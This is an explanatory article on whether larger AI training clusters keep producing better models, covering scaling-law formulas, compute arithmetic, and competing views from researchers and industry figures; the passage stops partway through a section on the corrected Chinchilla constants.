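# Do larger training clusters keep producing better AI models? Scaling laws, their limits and the evidence

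## What scaling laws and training clusters are

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's prediction error from its size, the amount of data it learns from and the amount of computing used to train it. Developers fit the formula to small models and use it to forecast the error of a very large one, which they can typically train only once, as Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues point out in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Training the large model requires a training cluster, which consists of many thousands of AI chips networked so that they can train a single model together. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

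### What a language model learns to do

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. It computes these probabilities from the preceding text using adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, software compares the probabilities with the token that came next and shifts each parameter slightly to make that token more probable. Pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, repeats this over trillions of tokens. In post-training, developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that succeed at a task.

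The loss measures how badly the model predicts. For one token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really followed. A model that gave the right token a probability of one in four has a loss of 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or 2 bits (the unit for logarithms to base 2). A model that was certain and right has a loss of zero. A lecture by Chang, *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, writes out the average over a whole text of n words:

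L = −(1/n) Σ log p(word i, given the words before it)

An average of 2 nats means that the model is about as unsure as someone choosing evenly among seven tokens.

### The loss formula

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss followed a power law in model size, data and compute, as long as neither of the other two limited performance. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. In their fit, doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95 for small and large models alike.

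Most later work starts from the version that Hoffmann and colleagues proposed:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants that the researchers fitted to the results of more than 400 training runs on models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes their fitting method as "widely used".

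E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have. It equals the entropy (the inherent unpredictability) of the text. For example, several words could plausibly follow "she ordered a cup of", and no model can always predict which one the writer chose. The term A/N^α is the loss added by the model's finite size, since even a perfectly trained network with only N parameters falls short of the ideal predictor. The term B/D^β is the loss added by finite training, since the model takes a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. The sum of these two terms is the reducible loss.

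Hoffmann and colleagues tested their results by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Their constants put its loss at about 1.92 nats, of which 1.69 is irreducible, 0.09 comes from the model's size and 0.14 from its data, though a re-analysis, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), disputes some of the constants. On these figures, nearly nine tenths of the loss would remain however large the cluster, but the other tenth or so accounts for the whole difference between a good model and a perfect one.

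The same constants show what a power law looks like. If a developer always splits the compute between model size and data in the best way, the reducible loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.155:

| Compute (start = 1) | Reducible loss (start = 1) | Fall since the row above | Logarithm (base 10) of reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | – | 0 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.155 |
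| 100 | 0.49 | 0.21 | −0.310 |
| 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.15 | −0.465 |

On ordinary axes, these numbers make a curve that drops steeply and then runs almost level, as if progress had nearly stopped. On logarithmic axes, where each equal step is a multiplication by ten, they make a straight line. Both plots are accurate because each tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the remaining reducible loss but requires ten times as much additional compute as the previous one. Halving the reducible loss takes about 88 times the compute.

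Only the reducible loss follows a straight line. The total loss must bend as it nears its floor, E, and *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) describes a straight line as an approximation "valid far above that floor". Kaplan and colleagues included no floor in their formula and saw no bend in their data, but they too expected the trend to flatten before the loss reached zero. So a flattening plot of total loss is not evidence that the law has failed. A bend in the reducible loss would be, but researchers can't measure that loss directly. They estimate the floor from the same runs and subtract it, as *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) does, and an error in the estimate can create or hide a bend.

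### Why training compute is about 6ND

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Researchers can estimate it well from just the number of model parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D).

Each parameter is a number by which the model multiplies an input before adding the result to a running sum. Passing one token forward through the model therefore takes about two operations per parameter, or 2N. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. Kaplan and colleagues put its cost at about twice that of the forward pass, because at each layer the software has to calculate how the error depends on the layer's parameters and also how it depends on the layer's inputs. That adds 4N. The total is 6N per token, and over D tokens:

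C ≈ 6ND

The rule omits some smaller computations. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives it by ignoring part of the computation for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates the tokens of a passage to one another. This is reasonable for short passages, but the rule gives too low a figure for very long ones.

The rule gives 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, for Chinchilla. That is close to the 5.76 × 10^23 that Hoffmann and colleagues give for Gopher, an older model with four times the parameters and about a quarter of the data. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tests with about the same compute. If C is fixed, doubling N halves D, so the loss formula has a lowest point between a huge model trained on little data and a small one trained on a great deal. Researchers call the split at that point compute-optimal. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded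 that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any extra compute into size.

The meaning of N is less clear for the many recent models that use a mixture of experts, in which a small routing network sends each token to only a few of the model's many parallel parts. Mixtral 8x7B, the example in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), has 47 billion parameters in total but uses 13 billion for any one token. It needs enough memory for all 47 billion but does only as much arithmetic as a 13-billion-parameter model. *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) notes that 6ND assumes that every parameter is used on every token, so for such models researchers count only the activated computation, and N in 6ND means active parameters. The loss formula is harder to adapt, because parameters that are inactive for a given token add no arithmetic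 but still store things the model has learned. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report from the chip company Nvidia, describes total parameters growing "much faster than per-token computation" in these designs.

### From chips and days to FLOP

The same total can also be calculated from the hardware. An accelerator is a chip built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. Epoch AI lists its usual features as circuits for multiplying matrices, very fast memory, and support for 16-bit or 8-bit number formats, which are less precise but faster.

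Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts often convert them to H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI counts one H100-equivalent as 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. An H100 runs at about half that rate on 16-bit numbers, roughly 10^15 operations per second, so confusing the two rates makes an estimate wrong by a factor of two. A cluster of newer, faster chips can equal a million H100s with far fewer than a million chips.

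No training run reaches its chips' peak arithmetic speed, because the chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. The share of that peak a run achieves is called its utilisation. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs.

Take 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% utilisation for 90 days. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, so:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

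A million such chips, at the same utilisation and for the same time, would give 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the run on 100,000 chips is about 15 times as large and the run on a million about 150 times. The GPT-4 estimate is rough because it relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. Ninety days is a realistic duration, since GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025).

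Setting 6ND equal to these totals, at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, gives the model and dataset sizes for each run. With 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, a model of about 1.6 trillion parameters could be trained on 32 trillion tokens, if every parameter were used for every token. The run on a million chips would train about 5 trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens. The largest models used in the original fit had 16 billion parameters, so either run would be far outside the range of evidence for the formula.

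"Training compute" normally means the compute used in the final training run alone, which can be misleading. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but that OpenAI probably spent more on developing GPT-5 overall, including experiments.

### A site is not a run

News reports tend to give the number of chips at a site, which is a whole data-centre campus. A cluster is the set of chips at a site that a fast network connects so they can work together, and a run is a single training of one model. The meaning of "cluster" varies, though. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) uses "GPU cluster" for chips on one continuous campus, and only some of these clusters have the high-bandwidth links that joint training needs.

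A site's total capacity can be much larger than the share used to train any one model. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a directory entry on a site in Memphis, Tennessee, put its capacity at 1.1 million H100-equivalents in August 2026, but three companies share it: Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI also owns the chips at a second Memphis site, but Anthropic has contracted for all of that site's capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. Outsiders often cannot tell who is using a site, or how much of it. Even a company with a site to itself will use many of the chips to answer users' requests or to try out ideas on smaller models.

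Lee calculated in December 2025 that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month, by dividing the site's computing power by the needs of one run. This doesn't show whether the site could complete a single run 23 times as large, because all the chips in a single run must exchange results continually, while separate runs need no connection with each other. Runs on the largest scale are recent. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called GPT-6 Astra "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs", according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. A run on a million chips would be up to ten times as large.

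### Three questions in one

People who ask whether scaling still works may be asking any of three questions. The first is whether the loss keeps falling along the fitted curve when N and D are far larger than in any run used to fit it. The loss could stop following the curve simply because developers run short of useful text and D stops growing.

They may instead mean ability. The loss is an average over all tokens, most of which have little to do with whether a model can prove a theorem or repair a program, and the formula doesn't convert 0.05 nats into a test score. Post-training can also make a model much better at a task without any change in the size of the pretraining run.

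Or they may mean the machine itself. In the usual method of training, the chips work through a batch of text, combine their results and update the parameters before starting the next step, so every chip has to wait for the slowest. In *Inside Prometheus*, Lee, Bayani and colleagues (2026) describe a Meta site in Ohio where hundreds of thousands of GPUs are already "functioning as a single machine", with roughly a million planned. They add that a fault in one host computer can slow or stop an entire job. The worked example accounts for such delays only through its assumption of 40% utilisation. If a million chips reached only 20%, the run would yield five times the compute of the smaller one instead of ten, and the loss formula, even if it held perfectly, would give a 22% cut in reducible loss instead of 30%.

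## Three views on whether larger clusters will keep paying

Most people who argue about scaling accept roughly the same curve but disagree about what it is worth. Some, such as Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expect more computing to keep producing more capable models. Others think extra computing no longer brings enough improvement. The philosopher Toby Ord and the computer scientist Sara Hooker think each further step brings too little for its cost, while Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and of the start-up Safe Superintelligence, thinks the next big advance needs a new idea instead. A third group, including researchers at Epoch AI and Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, accepts the curve but expects developers to run short of the chips, money or text needed to keep following it.

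### The case that returns will continue

Amodei helped write the 2020 paper in which Kaplan and colleagues fitted power laws to language models. He told Patel (2026), in *We are near the end of the exponential*, that he still holds a hypothesis from 2017 that he calls the "Big Blob of Compute". It holds that a few ingredients largely decide how good a model becomes, including raw compute, the quantity and quality of the data, the length of training, a training objective that keeps working at larger scale, and numerical stability. Amodei uses "the end of the exponential" to mean that AI is close to "a country of geniuses in a data center", not that the curve is about to flatten. He expects AI to get there in one to three years and is nearly certain it will by 2035.

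His boldest claim is about ability rather than loss. He has written that models improve predictably at "essentially every cognitive skill we are able to measure" as developers add compute and training tasks. He also thinks reinforcement learning scales the same way as pretraining. OpenAI made a similar claim in September 2024 for o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Ord's essay *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025) quotes the company's caption: "o1 performance smoothly improves with both train-time and test-time compute". Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while it works on an answer.

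People who hold this view also point out that developers have passed limits that critics announced. When OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, many readers thought it a waste to train a model more than 100 times larger than GPT-2 for moderate gains on tests. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a retrospective two years later, cites "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper" as a typical verdict. In late 2024 the prevailing view was again that model scaling had died, a conclusion *Is AI progress slowing down?* called premature. Amodei describes such swings of opinion as noise around "a smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities". In September 2026 he still called AI's growth "exponential", but by then he gave this as a reason for the industry to slow down, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*.

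A chief executive who sells AI models has an interest in saying that larger clusters will keep producing better ones. *Is AI progress slowing down?* treats industry leaders' reversals on scaling as proof that nobody should trust their forecasts. But since then, their forecasts have been more accurate than those of most other forecasters. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own. It found that superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

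| What forecasters had to predict | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
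| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Year in which AI solves an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | 2026 |

Todd predicted higher scores on both tests than most other forecasters did, so the typical forecaster missed by more than the first two rows show. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027.

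Other comparisons of forecasts with results are less lopsided. Epoch AI reviewed a survey of forecasts for the end of 2025 and judged most of the median answers pretty good. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the score 72.6%. The one bad miss was Cybench, where models scored 20 percentage points above the forecast. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI improves extremely fast, overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put actual progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. Todd's own estimate is 70–90%.

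Todd's result is strong evidence that AI progress has not stalled, but much weaker evidence about the effect of larger clusters. He attributes the progress to four drivers: pretraining, reinforcement learning, test-time compute and the software that lets models act as agents. A larger training cluster directly supports the first two, but his scores can't show how much each of the four contributed. They also can't show what the progress cost, which is what Ord complains about.

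### The case that more compute no longer buys enough

Ord starts from OpenAI's o1 chart, which plots accuracy on a competition for strong high-school mathematicians against compute. The points form a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying compute by the same factor. Computer scientists normally regard needing exponentially more compute for linear gains as a sign that a method is close to brute force.

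He then applies the same reading to the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, in which the loss L falls with compute C as:

L ∝ C^−0.05

An exponent of 0.05 is one twentieth. Turning the formula round gives the compute needed for a given loss:

C ∝ (1/L)^20

Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute (20 doublings). The original graph shows this, with the loss falling from 6 to 3 as compute grows a millionfold. When nothing else limits the model, halving the loss takes about 2,000 times the data (11 doublings) or 8,000 times the parameters (13 doublings). A tenfold larger run, such as the step from 100,000 chips to a million, would lower the loss by 11%.

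Ord compares these powers with what computer scientists regard as tractable. They usually call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow as a power of the desired result, rather than exponentially. Scaling meets that standard, but the powers they meet in practice seldom exceed three, and here the power is 20. Ord doesn't think better methods solve this. When he wrote, Epoch AI estimated that algorithmic progress divided the compute needed by about three each year. That reduces the compute needed to reach any given loss, but the next halving of the loss still takes a million times more compute than the last. He concludes that the scaling laws are "a proof of poor but predictable scaling".

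Ord's arithmetic is correct for his formula, but that formula has no floor below which loss cannot fall. With the constants of Hoffmann and colleagues, halving the reducible loss, the part above the floor, takes about 88 times the compute, not a million. Ord also defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, which is convenient but no more natural than several alternatives. For example, a loss of 3 nats represents the same uncertainty as choosing evenly among 20 tokens. If a tenfold larger run cuts that loss by 11%, to 2.67 nats, the choice narrows to 14 or 15 tokens. This sounds like a larger improvement than 11%, though it is the same one, and neither number measures what the model can do.

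Defenders of scaling reply that small falls in loss have come with large gains in ability. GPT-3 used roughly 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 roughly 70 times that of GPT-3. With the 0.05 exponent, each step would have lowered the loss by only about 19%. Even Ord calls each a "very perceptible leap", though he thinks that is the least one should expect from 70 times the resources. Defenders would answer that the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was worth the cost, because it turned a curiosity into a product with a very large market. The critics of GPT-3 in 2020 made the mistake of judging it by its test scores per unit of compute.

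Ord grants most of this. He writes that progress over time can be impressive even if progress per unit of resources isn't, and that real-world value may scale much better than any technical measure. If revenue grows more than in proportion to compute, each extra dollar of training earns more than the one before. He notes that this would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can. Revenue from each generation of models could then fund the next until something other than money ran out, or until the models could find better methods themselves.

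It is unclear whether revenue grows that fast. If a task twice as long is worth twice as much, as it would be at a fixed hourly wage, then doubling the length of tasks a model can handle could not pay for more than doubling the compute. The spending pays off only if longer tasks are worth more per hour or if greater reliability opens new markets. Recent revenue figures suggest that something like this is happening, but they reflect better post-training and better agents as well as larger training runs.

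Developers could also try to avoid diminishing returns by using compute to generate answers (test-time compute) instead of for training. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that this would help only for a time. It assumes that doubling one kind of compute and halving the other leaves performance unchanged, so adding ever more test-time compute runs into the same diminishing returns. The paper allows that heavy test-time compute might be qualitatively different, for example by making new types of pretraining possible.

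Hooker objects that size has become a poor guide to quality. She had already questioned whether bigger is always better in Hooker (2024), *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, an essay on laws that regulate models by their training compute. Her later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, compares small recent models with large older ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. Dubach (2026), *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, reports that she also plots two years of entries on a public leaderboard for open models and finds the same trend throughout. She credits techniques that add little training compute, including training on instructions, step-by-step reasoning and distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one.

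These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem. By the 6ND rule, a model with a twentieth of the parameters uses just as much compute if it is trained on twenty times as much text. Chinchilla beat the larger Gopher this way, and that result wasn't seen as evidence against scaling. The smaller models also use newer methods, so the comparisons can't show that a large model using those methods would be no better. And distillation requires training a large teacher model first.

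Hooker's claim that scaling laws reliably predict only the pretraining loss is better supported. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho found that performance on tasks scaled predictably in only 39% of the cases they examined. This undermines the promise of predictable returns more than the returns themselves, since performance can still jump when nobody forecast it. Hooker welcomes the lost predictability. "The less reliable gains from compute makes our purview as computer scientists interesting again," she writes.

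Sutskever also doubts that more compute will improve models enough, but he attributes this to how models learn. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he divides the recent history of AI into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025. Scaling appealed to companies as a low-risk investment, because they knew that adding more data and compute to the pretraining recipe would produce a better model. Research offers no such assurance. But the data is "very clearly finite", and the scale is now so large that he doubts everything "would be transformed" by another hundredfold increase, though he said "it would be different, for sure".

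Sutskever's reason is that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would bet on the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first. They score well on hard tests because developers train them on so many similar problems, but they make silly mistakes in ordinary use. For example, a model may introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second. He suspects that people learn by some principle that current training lacks. He says he has opinions on what it might be, but he won't discuss them in public.

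He also argues that finding such a principle doesn't require the largest clusters. Researchers trained AlexNet, the image-recognition network that began the deep-learning boom in 2012, on two GPUs. No experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64 GPUs. Patel objected that the transformer became the standard only after people tested it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed.

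Sutskever's claim is narrower than the headlines suggested. In the same interview he said that more compute helps anyone who wants to build the very best system, especially when all the competitors use similar methods, and that Google's Gemini team appeared to have found a way to get more out of pretraining. He later added that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing, as The Decoder (2025) reported. His company also has an interest in this view. It had raised $3 billion, far less than its largest rivals, so it needs good ideas to be able to beat bigger clusters.

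The question remains unsettled a year later. AI models have since solved open mathematics problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, which is hard to reconcile with the comparison to an over-drilled student. Sutskever could reply that developers can drill a model most easily in mathematics, because software can check the answers.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, is more sceptical. Dubach reports his view that GPT-5 was only marginally better than GPT-4, whereas the gains from earlier versions had been obvious to anyone. An essay in Fortune (2025) describes scaling laws as "mere observations that might not hold forever", like Moore's law, the long trend in chip production that arguably began to slow about a decade earlier. This is fair, since no theory guarantees that the curve will hold at sizes nobody has tried. But Marcus's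 forecasts have fared badly. According to Todd, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted the recent progress in mathematics in July 2025, and Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

### The case that the inputs run out first

Someone can accept the scaling curve and the value of moving along it and still expect a slowdown. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives the most detailed argument of this kind, though it concerns a company's whole stock of compute rather than a single training run. OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, so its stock grew about fourfold each year. The world's stock of AI compute only tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic can grow faster than the world's stock for a while by taking a larger share of it, and they have room to do so because together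 they used perhaps 15–20% of the operating total at the end of 2025.

That room disappears quickly. Epoch AI gives an example in which the two companies start with a 20% share and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. Their share grows by a third each year and reaches about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the world makes chips. To keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, even after allowing for cheaper computing. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, or nearly 1% of everything the world produces. Epoch AI concludes that the growth of compute is "not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon". Even with flat spending, though, the stock of chips would still grow for years, the chips would improve, and companies could go on training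 new models, so Epoch AI does not predict an abrupt stop.

Money could run short sooner than chips. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, asked in 2024 whether anyone would train models that cost hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars, and said that at some point "the scaling paradigm breaks down". Amodei has a similar worry about his own company. Data centres take so long to build that developers must order them based on forecast revenue. He said that if growth turned out to be fivefold a year instead of tenfold, or came a year late, "then you go bankrupt" (quoted in Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). Although he is a prominent believer in scaling, he therefore buys less compute than he could use if he were certain of being right.

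Nesov's post *Slowdown After 2028* combines the limit on compute with a "data wall", a shortage of text for mixture-of-experts models, which get more from each unit of compute but need more data to do so. Nesov also raises, as a possibility and not a finding, that reinforcement learning may have a ceiling. In some experiments a model trained this way succeeded more often on a single try, but the original pretrained model caught up when it had hundreds of tries at each problem. If the point at which they meet is a ceiling, reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally but cannot take it much further. Pretraining, and therefore the size of the cluster, would then set the limit again.

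Networks and electricity are also constraints. A developer with a million chips may be unable to keep them all usefully busy on one model or to power them all at one site.

### Where the views conflict

Ord distinguishes three things that people tend to confuse when they discuss scaling: the scaling law itself, the yearly growth in the compute developers use to train their leading models, and the value of scaling, meaning the practical benefit of each tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

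There is little disagreement about the scaling law itself. Ord thinks it may well hold and would not be surprised if the curve had no kink. Hooker accepts it for the pretraining loss, and Nesov's projections depend on it. Sutskever doubts how well models generalise, which average prediction error could easily miss. Only the argument from Moore's law casts doubt on the curve itself, and it gives no reason to expect a break at any particular size.

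Amodei and Ord also disagree less than they seem to. Amodei's exponential describes progress over time, while Ord's arithmetic concerns progress per unit of compute. If compute grows severalfold every year, poor returns on each unit can still add up to fast progress, and both men would be right until that growth slowed. The optimists' case therefore depends more on the growth of compute than on the shape of the curve.

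Ord and Epoch AI disagree about how fast training compute is growing, partly because they count different things. Ord thinks that the growth of pretraining compute in leading models has fallen from more than tenfold a year to less than threefold. His evidence was that almost three years after GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model had used only about twice as much training compute as GPT-4, and that the much larger GPT-4.5 had disappointed the company. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs grow four to five times a year, but warns that it has had little data on closed models since early 2025. A company can quadruple its chips every year and use most of the new ones to serve users, run experiments or do reinforcement learning. OpenAI's later run on more than 100,000 GPUs, for GPT-6 Astra, suggests that the pause in the growth of single runs was temporary.

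They disagree most about the value of scaling. Ord believes that each tenfold increase in pretraining now brings less than it used to, perhaps because models have already been trained on all the books and only things like Reddit comments are left. He estimates that pretraining's contribution to progress has roughly halved since the years before GPT-4. He thinks reinforcement learning scales poorly too, and that most of its benefit comes from teaching models to make use of longer reasoning, which costs more every time someone uses the model. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning scales just as pretraining did.

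Amodei and Epoch AI may disagree only about timing. Epoch AI holds that compute can't keep growing at this rate without an economic transformation, which Amodei expects. If AI speeds up the economy before developers have used up the spare chips, the extra output can pay for the next round of data centres, but if the speed-up comes a few years later, compute growth will slow in the meantime.

Some versions of the dispute have no answer at all. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, distinguish the claim that error falls as a power of compute, which a measurement could refute, from the claim that new abilities will emerge as it falls. They argue that nothing could refute the claim about abilities, because it doesn't specify which will appear or when. The questions that divide the parties and do have answers are narrower:

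- How much ability does a tenfold larger pretraining run add when the data and methods stay the same? Comparisons of new models with old ones, whether Hooker's or Todd's, change everything at once.
- Does compute for reinforcement learning keep paying as it grows, and does it give models abilities that they lacked after pretraining?
- How fast is the compute in the largest single runs growing, as distinct from the number of chips that a company owns?
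- Can developers find or make enough useful text for runs ten or a hundred times larger, and can they keep a million chips working on one model?
- Will revenue from each generation of models grow fast enough to pay for the next one before the leading companies have absorbed most of the world's AI chips?

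## How well the loss formula predicts larger runs

All three camps rely on a formula that researchers fitted to models much smaller than the ones in dispute. How much to trust it depends on how researchers fit it, how far they extend it and how closely larger runs have matched its predictions. The formula has done well in the few published tests, but researchers have made one expensive mistake with it, and outsiders can't check it against the largest recent runs.

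### Fitting the formula

A forecast starts with many small training runs that vary both the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D). One way to find the best balance between the two is to train models of several sizes with the same compute budget, so that larger models see less text, and plot loss against size. The points form a U-shaped curve, and the lowest point marks the compute-optimal size for that budget. Hoffmann and colleagues did this for nine budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP. They then plotted the optimal sizes against compute on logarithmic axes and extended a straight line through them to predict the best size for larger budgets.

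Equal-compute curves show the best split, but they don't give a formula for the loss. For that, researchers make a parametric fit, in which a program adjusts the five constants in L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β until the formula's losses are as close as possible to the measured ones. Hoffmann and colleagues gave less weight to runs with unusually large errors, so that a few odd runs would not distort the curve. With the constants in hand, the team can put in the N and D of a planned run to forecast its loss, and algebra gives the best size for any compute C:

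N = G(C/6)^a, where a = β/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β))

If α and β are equal, a is one half, and size and data should grow at the same rate.

### Kaplan's advice and Chinchilla's correction

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues concluded that model size N should grow with compute C as C^0.73, and the number of training tokens D only as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. The largest models of the next two years fitted this pattern. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, yet each was trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

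The 2020 paper also implied that its compute formula would fail at some scale. The formula had the loss falling as C^−0.050 when compute was used in the best way. But under the recommended split, the amount of text grows very slowly, and the paper's separate fit for limited data implied that the loss could then fall no faster than C^−0.03. The two lines cross at about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, with a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten. Beyond that point, the compute formula predicts a lower loss than the amount of text allows, so it had to fail there or earlier. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that the crossing might be where language models have extracted all the reliable information in text.

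Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate how the best model size grows with compute, and got exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. Ten times the compute should therefore be spent on training a model about three times larger on about three times as much text. For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, they predicted a best size between 40 and 70 billion parameters, and they trained Chinchilla at the top of that range. The budget was about 190 times the largest one in their equal-compute curves, so Chinchilla's win over Gopher was a real test of the extrapolated split between size and text. It was a weaker test of the loss curve, since they had only those two runs at that scale and none at budgets in between. They also noticed that the best size grew slightly more slowly at their highest budgets, so a straight line may overstate the best size for very large runs.

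The new split also removes most of the contradiction in the 2020 paper. If text grows with the square root of compute (C), the data-limited loss in that paper's fit falls as C^−0.0475, almost as fast as the compute trend of C^−0.050, so the two curves cross at a much larger amount of compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step shifts the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually during a run, and a model does best when this schedule ends at about the same time as training. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and estimated the loss from shorter training using measurements taken partway through a run, when the learning rate was still high. Those losses were higher than a properly scheduled short run would have reached, so training on less text looked less effective than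 it was. Most of the models Kaplan and colleagues trained were also much smaller than Hoffmann's, many with fewer than 100 million parameters.

Later work pointed to another cause of the discrepancy. Kaplan and colleagues did not count the embedding parameters, which form the table that turns each token into numbers. This table makes up a larger share of small models than of large ones, so leaving it out changes how model size appears to grow. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) reproduced the discrepancy with two-layer models by changing whether they counted these parameters. *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey by Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), describes a study that traced the gap to four choices: the learning rate's initial warm-up, its later decay, the parameter count and the tuning of other training settings. Changing these choices reproduced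 either paper's answer.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the corrected split reduces the compute needed to reach the same loss by a factor of 1.75 for a model on the scale of GPT-2, and by a factor of four for one on the scale of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Under the old split, developers used more compute than necessary for each improvement, but extra compute still helped.

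### The corrected constants

The constants in Hoffmann and colleagues' parametric fit imply that a model of Chinchilla's scale should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, but their other two methods gave about 20, the ratio they used.

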